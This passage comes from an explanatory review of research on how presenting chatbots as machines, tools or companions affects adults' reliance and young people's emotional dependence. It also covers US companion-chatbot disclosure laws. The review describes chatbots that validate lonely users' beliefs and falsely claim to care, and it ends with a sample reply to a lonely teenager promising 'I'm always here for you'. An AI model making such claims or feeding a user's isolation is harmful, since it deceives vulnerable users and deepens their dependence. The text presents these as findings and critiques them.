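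Reported trust, by contrast, was higher after the tool video than after the companion video. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48), and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Explaining how a program picks its next word can apparently make the program seem more approachable.

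The second study, nine months later, tested what people did. Another 604 adults watched either a video or no video and answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a reply of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared. Half of the replies were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves.

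People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos made no detectable difference. The rate was 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. The tool video produced the most reported trust in the first study but the lowest agreement with Theta here, though the difference in agreement could easily be due to chance.

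Theta's contradictions affected agreement far more than any video did, which partly supports the sceptic. People agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones. But the machine video did change how people reacted to the contradictions. Those who had watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the contradictory ones.

### Why more doubt didn't mean more right answers

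Half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer, so whether the fall to 57% is a success for the machine frame depends on which replies people stopped believing. In one reply, Theta correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then said that the government had completely banned diving there. In another, Theta wrongly said that food takes about 30 seconds to reach the stomach, then said that most studies put it at about seven seconds. Someone who rejected Theta's answer both times would get one question right and one wrong.

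Suppose people see 100 contradictory replies, 50 right and 50 wrong, and at first accept 62 of them without telling the two kinds apart. The table shows two ways acceptance could fall to 57. Because each question has only two answers, rejecting a wrong reply means choosing the right answer.

| | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 31 | 31 | 50 |
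| People drop five wrong replies | 31 | 26 | 55 |
| People drop five right replies | 26 | 31 | 45 |

When half the replies are right, people's score (the share of questions they answer correctly) is 50% plus half of the acceptance rate for right replies minus the rate for wrong ones. If both rates fell by the same amount, the score would stay at 50%.

Across the whole sample, Chen and colleagues found that people answered 45% of the questions correctly whether Theta was consistent or contradicted itself, although they agreed with it far less when it contradicted itself. This was slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. People accepted wrong replies more often than right ones (80% against 71%), probably because many of the questions had surprising answers. The researchers don't report that the machine group answered more questions correctly than the others.

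The value of extra doubt also depends on how often the system is right. If 75 of the 100 replies were right, dropping five at random would, on average, lose 3.75 right answers and avoid 1.25 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.5. If only 30 were right, dropping five would bring a net gain of two. A real chatbot that contradicts itself may well be wrong more often than one that doesn't, in which case the machine group's suspicion would be useful. Theta's contradictions were not a sign of lower accuracy, because the researchers had made contradictory replies right exactly as often as consistent ones.

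*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested interfaces rather than frames, gives a real example of the first case. The AI's advice was correct 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice, which works out to about 62 good decisions per 100. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%, or about 67 good decisions per 100. They did better with the second interface mainly because they accepted more of the advice, and most of it was correct. They were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

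The machine group's doubt might be more useful outside the laboratory, where people can check an answer elsewhere. Across all the groups, people spent about 20 seconds longer on contradictory replies than on consistent ones. They wanted to ask a follow-up question after 43% of contradictory replies and 22% of consistent ones, but Theta couldn't answer. A parent who notices that a chatbot has contradicted itself about a medicine can phone a pharmacist. A frame that made such calls more common would improve decisions even if the parent learned nothing about medicine from it.

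The results for consistent replies are more worrying. Half of these replies were wrong, yet viewers of the machine video agreed with 87% of them overall. Learning that a program calculates likely words didn't make people doubt replies with no obvious sign of error.

### Intelligence, feelings and taking advice

The companion video strengthened belief that the AI had a mind but did not detectably raise agreement, which is odd if people rely more on machines they think have minds. One reason may be that different mental capacities affect reliance differently. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came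 from earlier participants, so it was about as accurate (62.5%) as people's own first answers (62.7%).

The advice conflicted with people's first answers on 39% of the questions, and they switched on 58% of those. Switching barely improved their final score, which was 63.1%. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. Their ratings averaged 59 for traits such as memory and reasoning and 12 for traits such as happiness and fear.

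People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of feeling took it slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional system as volatile or biased, and so as a poor guide to facts. Belief that ChatGPT was conscious had a weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a positive link. Yet people who thought it more conscious also said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Asking only about trust would therefore have wrongly suggested that people who think ChatGPT is conscious rely more on its advice.

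This pattern matters for the advice to tell children that a device has no feelings. If it holds for children too, believing this wouldn't make them accept fewer wrong answers, and it could even make the device seem more authoritative. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found something similar when children took a thinking robot's word over an emotional robot's. But Colombatto and colleagues measured people's existing beliefs without changing them. For instance, the participants who used apps such as Replika most also took less advice, and they may differ from other people in ways unrelated to their beliefs about minds. The pattern might also reverse for questions about a relationship or an illness, where an adviser's supposed feelings could count in its favour.

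In their second study, Chen and colleagues found that people who credited language models with more cognitive capacity agreed with Theta more, while belief in emotional capacity was not detectably linked to agreement. These results may also explain why the companion video had so little effect on behaviour. Each extra point of cognitive belief went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing, and the video had raised that belief by roughly half a point in the first study. If the link is causal, half a point would raise agreement from 75.5% to about 77%, close to the 76.6% observed in the companion group. A study of this size could not reliably detect such a small change.

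Using the system can also weaken a frame's effect. Viewers of the companion video who rated the models' cognitive capacity after answering Theta's questions gave them 5.41, while those who rated them beforehand gave 5.83. For the tool video, the ratings were 4.79 after and 5.33 before. These comparisons were exploratory, but they fit the sceptic's view that experience comes to matter more than an introduction. The lower ratings seem to come from seeing contradictions, which appeared in half of Theta's replies. People respond mainly to the machine behaviour they can see. In the population task, where mistakes were much harder to spot, people who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to take it, and participants did not become warier as the task went on.

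### Motives, wording and job titles

A language model's replies depend on what the user types, unlike Theta's, which were fixed, so the sceptic can't assume that the machine behaves the same whatever people call it. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), who told people that a chatbot offering mental health support had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Everyone then talked to the same system. Those who believed it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and the introduction had a larger effect when the chatbot was more sophisticated. The researchers also saw signs that the user and the chatbot reinforced the user's first impression as they talked.

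This is a serious problem for the sceptical view. A girl who thinks her device is kind may speak to it warmly and get warmer replies, which then look like proof of its kindness. The frame would then be changing the machine's behaviour, so their effects would be hard to separate. However, the main results concern people who *perceived* a caring motive, and not everyone accepted the motive they heard about, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who find chatbots caring. The outcomes were also impressions of the chatbot, so they don't show that anyone acted on bad advice.

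General information about AI seems to affect trust much less. Guidi and colleagues had 280 Italian adults read a history of AI, a technical account of its abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then rated imaginary AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Neither text about AI changed trust compared with the recipe. The system's purpose mattered more. Participants trusted insurance systems the most and relationship systems the least. A history of AI contains little about the particular system being rated, so this result doesn't contradict the one on motives.

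Silva Luna and colleagues varied the wording more directly. In their first experiment, 862 German adults read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. When the article stressed the risks of AI, describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by about half a point out of seven compared with a neutral description. When the article stressed progress, the effect disappeared. This wording makes the chatbot sound like a machine without explaining what it lacks, and it promises precision and objectivity that a language model can't guarantee. A father who says "it's only a computer" may unintentionally give the same impression.

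In their second experiment, 868 people chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Some used "Kai", which had a human portrait and a warm manner, and others used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a factual manner. Kai's users felt more of a personal connection, by about half a point, but the two groups didn't reliably differ in how much they trusted the bot, how credible they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. People rated the bots but made no decisions with them, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have acted differently on Kai's advice.

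Two further experiments measured a form of behaviour. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance* (Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik, 2025), 592 people used an AI system for help with electricity tariffs whose prices vary over time. The facts stayed the same, but some people read a positive description of the system's autonomy or ability to learn and others read a negative one. Describing its learning ability positively raised trust, and people who trusted the system more relied on it more, but describing its autonomy positively reduced reliance. Perhaps hearing that a system acts well by itself makes people worry about losing control of their bills.

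The other experiment tested the effect of job titles. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article from a research group on the digital economy, reports that 31% of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources said they already present AI as a teammate or employee. Emma Wiles and colleagues asked managers to review work labelled as coming from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the label made little difference for most of them. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label reduced error detection by about 16%.

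Wiles attributes this to a shift in blame. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who has started calling the spreadsheet Steve may decide that Steve made it. If she is right, people checked less because the label made checking seem like someone else's job, and trust in the AI's accuracy may have mattered little. Bryson similarly worries that treating machines as persons lets their owners avoid responsibility.

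This result comes from a minority of the managers, split between three labels. They were not randomly assigned to workplaces that list AI on the organisation chart, and those workplaces may differ from others in many ways. The result is still a useful hint about when a label works. Calling a program an employee during the experiment did little by itself, and seems to have mattered only for managers whose own workplaces treated AI that way every day. By the same reasoning, the word "friend" would have more influence in a family that sets a place at the table for the device than it would from packaging alone.

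### Belief, reported trust and behaviour

These adult experiments used different tasks and measures, so the table compares the direction of the results and not their size.

| Presentation | Belief in a mind | Reported trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | No detectable change | Between tool and companion; higher when an article on AI's risks called a chatbot precise and objective | Less agreement with self-contradictory replies, but no overall change |
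| Tool | No detectable change | Higher than after the companion video | No overall change in agreement |
| Companion or colleague | More thought and feeling after the companion video | Lower than after the tool video, but higher among people who saw caring motives | No overall change in agreement; weaker checking of an "AI employee" in some workplaces |

None of these researchers tested the toy frame. Someone who hears a fact from Barnacle the pirate might doubt it because pirates tell tall stories, or might ignore the character and take the fact as seriously as any other. We can't tell which from the results for tools and companions.

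Frames changed beliefs more readily than behaviour. Chen and colleagues conclude the same about their own videos, but they also note that their task was short and had low stakes, with questions such as whether gorillas have denser hair than humans. A frame that has no effect on a quiz might matter when someone is deciding whether to accept a chatbot's view of a quarrel with her husband, because belief in its goodwill could have more influence there. Framing might also matter less in such cases, because people tend to think harder about decisions with consequences.

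The studies of children didn't measure whether they rely more on wrong answers under one frame than another. Vollmer and colleagues counted how often children repeated robots' wrong answers but didn't vary how they presented the robots. Van Straten and colleagues varied what children heard about a robot, then asked them about its honesty and secrets, but gave them no false answers to accept or reject. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi came closest. They varied what the robots could do and recorded which robot's made-up word children accepted, but because the words were made up, neither robot was wrong.

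The adult results are a doubtful guide to how children would respond. The video presenting AI as a machine had only one effect on adults' behaviour, which depended on their noticing that a paragraph contradicted itself. A seven-year-old listening to a voice may not remember the first sentence by the fourth. Adults in the line experiment also resisted robots that children followed. A parent could compensate for some of this by asking the child, after an answer, whether anything in it sounded odd. That would train the skill the machine frame seems to depend on, however the parent had described the device.

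## Does framing limit emotional dependence?

Asking a child whether an answer sounded odd may teach her to notice mistakes, but it does little for a child who turns to a device every evening because she is sad. Researchers have studied this emotional dependence by comparing speaking styles, following people who use chatbots every day, and reading what heavy users write.

### Two ways to answer an upset student

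Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied framing through a chatbot's conversational style. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two conversations, in random order, in which a chatbot replies to a student whose classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to write both conversations at almost the same length, and in both the chatbot encourages the student to raise the problem with the group.

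In the relational version, the chatbot replies, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it replies, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the gap in standard deviations.

| What the adolescents rated | Relational | Transparent | Standardized difference |
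|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 |

The abstract describes the two styles as similarly helpful, even though the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust. This is because the statistical test, which adjusted for background characteristics such as age and gender, gave a p-value of 0.082 for helpfulness, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.015 for trust. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that the styles are equally helpful, and the adjustment seems to have greatly affected the result. Each adolescent rated both chatbots, and with these averages and spreads, a direct comparison of the two helpfulness ratings would give a gap at least three times its standard error, when about two is enough for significance.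 It is safer to conclude that the adolescents found the transparent replies somewhat less helpful, though still helpful.

Setting aside those who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure, 67% of the adolescents preferred the relational one, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious, but 53% still chose the relational chatbot for their child, while 29% chose the transparent one.

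Adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent style (46.6 against 51.9). They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6). Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents. However, an average young person scores 50 on these scales, so the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were about as anxious as their peers, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one were less anxious than average. Since most adolescents preferred the relational style, that preference is a poor way to identify those at risk.

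The adolescents in the study judged a conversation between a chatbot and an imaginary student, so "emotionally close" describes how the chatbot came across, not a bond they had formed with it. The two versions also differed in more than honesty. The relational chatbot said it was proud of the student and called them brave, while the transparent one cited research and referred to itself as "it". Some readers may have preferred the relational version because it was kinder. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in warmth may have contributed to the results, and they didn't test a reply that was both warm and candid.

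Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oh and colleagues in which people had real conversations with a chatbot that encourages exercise. After a week, people who had used a relational version felt a stronger bond with it than people who had used a non-relational one. Style can therefore affect closeness in actual use, but a week with an exercise chatbot provides little evidence about dependence.

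### What happens over weeks of use

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, 155 remained. The two groups didn't differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and again after two (about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by the third week. It is unclear whether this wish was good or bad for them, because someone who wants a person to talk to "right now" might phone a friend or open Replika.

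Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 respondents in the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. This is reassuring about the average person paid to try a companion in a study, but less so about people who seek one out. A trial of this size could also miss a rare problem completely. If 2% of users became dependent, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 78 people who finished in the Replika group did.

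Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a larger trial by Fang and colleagues, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic and either text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used the chatbot, so these changes might have happened without it. People who talked to it for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence, though these differences were also small. Participants chose how long to talk, so long conversations may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to talk for longer.

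The same article describes a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues that did have a comparison group. The researchers encouraged 89 randomly chosen people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot every day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to enjoy other people's company more. Attachment can apparently grow for over a month without leading to dependence, at least in adults who volunteer for a study. People may not have grown attached to older chatbots at all. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, participants came to like a chatbot called Mitsuku less and confide in it less over three weeks.

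We learn more from these trials about using chatbots than about how to present them. The neutral and engaging voices in the study by Fang and colleagues were the closest thing to two different frames, but the harmful patterns that Guingrich and Graziano report from that study concern time spent talking to the chatbot.

The effect of a plain presentation may also fade. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used companion apps chat once a week with a deliberately generic bot. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who are used to a companion may gradually treat any friendly chatbot as one, whatever it looks like. The study included no newcomers to companion apps, so it can't show whether they would do the same.

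### Knowing that it is artificial

Posts by young users suggest that knowing an AI companion is artificial offers little protection against emotional dependence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that seemed to come from teenagers. The posts described comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence, less time with other people and trouble at school. Some users felt guilty towards a companion, or grieved for one, even though they knew it was artificial.

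The study used a language model to estimate which writers were 13 to 17. The model relied mostly on stated ages, with mentions of teachers and exams as supporting clues, but nobody verified the ages. The posts can't show how common attachment, distress and overuse are, because the researchers searched for words about them and because teenagers who know their chatbot is a program and feel fine about it have little reason to post. The study does show that a person can know a companion is a program and still suffer over it, which is a problem for any approach that relies on understanding alone.

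Signs of reliance are also much more common than visible harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. Signs of reliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or handing important judgments to the chatbot, appeared in 63% of the conversations but in only about 10% of the users' messages. The study found evidence of harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

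Harm doesn't always show in a transcript, since a user may not mention the friends she has stopped seeing. But a chatbot that warned users at every sign of reliance would interrupt many people who were doing well. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and build on one another, and responding more strongly as the signs accumulate.

### Does seeing a mind in the machine cause dependence?

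If people become dependent on a chatbot because they see it as humanlike, then presenting it as a machine or giving it a transparent style should reduce their dependence. But loneliness might lead people both to see a mind in the chatbot and to depend on it, in which case correcting the belief would not address the loneliness.

Experimental evidence suggests that a need for company can make machines seem more human. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2008 study by Epley and colleagues in which people told they were likely to end up alone attributed more of a mind to technology. In their own trial, participants who wanted company on the first day tended to see Replika as more humanlike over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness itself had almost no correlation with how humanlike Replika seemed (0.03). Loneliness is different from wanting company, since a lonely person may have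 given up on company and a person with plenty of friends may still badly want to talk.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more (0.52), mostly for the better. But seeing it as more humanlike was not linked to their social health scores. Guingrich and Graziano calculate that seeing the chatbot as humanlike accounted for about 57% of the connection between wanting company and reporting an effect on relationships. Wanting company could therefore make the chatbot seem more human, which in turn gives it more influence. The calculation can't establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned only the activity, not how human Replika seemed to participants.

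People who see a chatbot as humanlike can be more likely to depend on it even if seeing it that way doesn't cause dependence. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who badly want company, 60 see their chatbot as humanlike. In another group of 100 who don't want company, 20 do. Suppose 30% of the first group and 5% of the second become dependent, regardless of how they see the chatbot. Among the 80 people who see it as humanlike, 19 are dependent (24%), compared with 16 of the other 120 (13%). The first rate is nearly double the second, but changing how people see the chatbot would not prevent any cases, because the difference comes entirely from how many people in each category want company.

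In real life, influence may well run in both directions. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a chatbot validates a lonely user's beliefs, the user grows closer to it and sees less of other people, and fewer people remain to question those beliefs. The researchers report that the harmful outcomes in two studies by OpenAI and MIT occurred mainly among the most isolated participants, but they concede that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier for a chatbot to influence. Guingrich and Graziano found that the 31 more vulnerable people in their Replika group reported no greater effects than the other 47, although the groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

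Distress may come before dependence, at least for some teenagers. Kim and colleagues cite research in which anxiety and depression at 13 predicted a stronger tendency to use technology for company and escape, which can increase dependence on AI. Framing can't give a teenager more friends, but it could affect whether the chatbot encourages her to look for some. That encouragement may matter more than what she believes about the chatbot's inner life.

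### What New York and California require

Lawmakers have mostly relied on shaping what users believe about chatbots. New York and California both require companies to tell some or all users that a companion chatbot isn't human.

New York's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), took effect on 5 November 2025. California's governor approved SB 243 three weeks earlier. The table sets out both rules, using two sources for California's: ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* for minors and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) for other users.

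| | New York | California (SB 243, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive a notice | Users of any age | Users whom the chatbot could mislead into thinking it is human, and all users the company knows are under 18 |
| How often | At the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | For known minors, at least every three hours of continued use |
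| What the notice conveys | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human, and minors should take a break |

California went further on 10 September 2026, when its governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Companies must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). This closes a gap in the 2025 law, which covered only the minors a company knew about. The new law also limits how long minors can chat and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI supported the law. The three-hour interval for minors may not last, because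 the bill rewrites part of the 2025 law and adds a chapter on children's safety (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*).

A teenager who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening would spend seven hours a week with it but never talk long enough to see the three-hour reminder in either state. In New York, she would still see the notice at the start of each day's conversation.

The section of New York law in force requires only a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, writes that the notice also states that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but that phrase comes from a separate bill published by the New York State Senate. Many children believe that a machine can have feelings without being human or alive, so they could accept the required notice completely and still think that the chatbot misses them.

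### Could reminders do harm?

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in an opinion paper that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may fail or even backfire. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they reason that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or turn others at school against them. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could encourage the closeness it is meant to prevent.

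Both researchers also worry that reminding users a chatbot isn't a person could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". For someone with nobody else to talk to, a reminder may make the loneliness worse. In the most serious cases, Campos-Castillo warns, it could contribute to suicidal thinking in a user who longs to join the chatbot. This concern deserves attention, but it is based on a very small number of deaths in which many other things may have played a part. Both researchers think reminders could be useful in some settings, and they expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional.

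If users already know they are talking to an AI, a reminder can sadden them or encourage them to confide only by bringing that knowledge to mind. Supporters of reminders rely on the same effect. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that interrupting them disrupts the process of becoming attached. Supporters and critics therefore both expect a reminder to change how users feel in the moment, but they disagree about whether users will then log off or feel worse.

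Some users don't know what they are talking to, or lose track of it, and a reminder is an honest and easy way to tell them. A suggestion to take a break could also help without changing any beliefs, by giving a tired teenager a moment to stop. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating statements about a chatbot's limits over time, because they think this could reduce false beliefs without making the chatbot cold. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), by contrast, advises lawmakers against relying on warning labels or regulating time limits.

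### What experiments say about disclaimers

In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) cite Wester and colleagues (2024) and Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) as evidence that standard disclaimers often have limited effects in real use. Their own experiments instead tested a chatbot that mentions being an AI during a conversation. They used a language model to simulate 2,240 short conversations in which the chatbot either had one kind of behaviour, such as expressing emotions, claiming a relationship with the user or describing itself as an AI, or had no special behaviour. People then rated the chatbots without knowing that the conversations were simulated.

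In a study of 628 American adults, people found chatbots that described themselves as AI less likeable than those that didn't, and were less willing to rely on them for information. The researchers report no such fall in emotional trust, which includes willingness to share something sensitive. If that pattern held in real use, a disclaimer would make people doubt a chatbot's facts but keep confiding in it. That might improve their decisions, but it would do little to limit emotional dependence.

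Unexpectedly, companion-like behaviour also made chatbots less likeable and less trusted. Claims of a relationship, such as calling the user "my darling", had the worst effect. A second experiment with 3,646 people in four countries confirmed that people disliked companion-like behaviour, though the effects were small. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that adolescents liked the relational chatbot better. But many of the simulated users wanted a fact or an opinion, and an endearment is out of place in an answer about the oldest city in Spain, whereas Kim and colleagues' student was upset and needed sympathy. Kim and colleagues also compared affection only with disclaimers, so their adolescents might have liked a plain, kind reply at least as much as either. Both studies asked people to judge conversations they had no part in, and a chatbot may seem ridiculous when it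 is talking to a stranger but not when it is talking to them.

The experiment with 14 interruptions is the nearest thing to a repeated reminder in the research on children. The interruptions hardly changed how close children felt to a robot, but the children had only just met it and weren't relying on it for comfort.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to randomly vary the timing and wording of notices among people who already use a companion, then record how long those people kept talking, whether they felt worse afterwards and how much they saw of their friends. Laestadius calls finding out when to send reminders and when to pause them a critical research priority. Until someone does this research, the laws and much of the case against them rest on plausible guesses.

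### "Do you care about me?"

Suppose the girl with the talking device is now 13. She has changed schools, eats lunch alone and talks to a chatbot most evenings. One night she asks it, "Do you care about me?"

| Style | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Relational | "Of course I care about you. I'm always here for you, whatever happens." |
| Transparent | "As an AI, I do not have feelings. Many students feel lonely after changing schools, and joining a club often helps." |
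| Warm but candid | "I'm a computer program, so I can't care about you the way a person can. Eating lunch alone every day sounds really hard. Is there anyone at home or at school you could tell? We can work out what to say." |

Judging by the ratings in Kim and colleagues' study, she would probably like the relational reply best, trust it most and feel closest to the chatbot. Whether she would also become dependent is much less certain, because the trials that followed people for weeks didn't compare replies like these. Either way, the reply has faults. Nobody has good grounds for telling her that the chatbot cares. The chatbot also can't promise to always be there, since the company could close, and California now limits how long someone her age may chat. Finally, the reply gives her no reason to talk to anyone else. The relational chatbot in the study encouraged the student to speak to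 the group, so this last fault is easy to fix.

The transparent reply should make her feel less close to the chatbot, and she may also find it less helpful. If she is as isolated as she sounds, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's worry applies here more than almost anywhere. She asked for comfort and could easily hear the first sentence as a refusal. The advice about clubs is sensible, but she may not read that far. She might put the chatbot away and go downstairs to her father, or she might look for an app that gives a nicer answer.

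The warm but candid reply should keep most of the relational chatbot's appeal if the adolescents in the study liked that chatbot for its sympathy, but lose much of it if they liked hearing that it cared. Some loss seems likely, because children felt less close to a robot that described its own limits. That loss would be acceptable if she ends up talking to someone, but no study described here has tested whether a question like the one in the reply would lead her to do so.

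The question could also hurt if her answer is "nobody". The chatbot would then need to offer something better than the same suggestion, such as the name of a school counsellor or a youth helpline number. If she says anything about harming herself, it should immediately direct her to crisis support and a trusted adult, in whatever style it has been using. If she asks the same question the next evening, it can answer briefly and honestly, then ask whether she managed to talk to her father.
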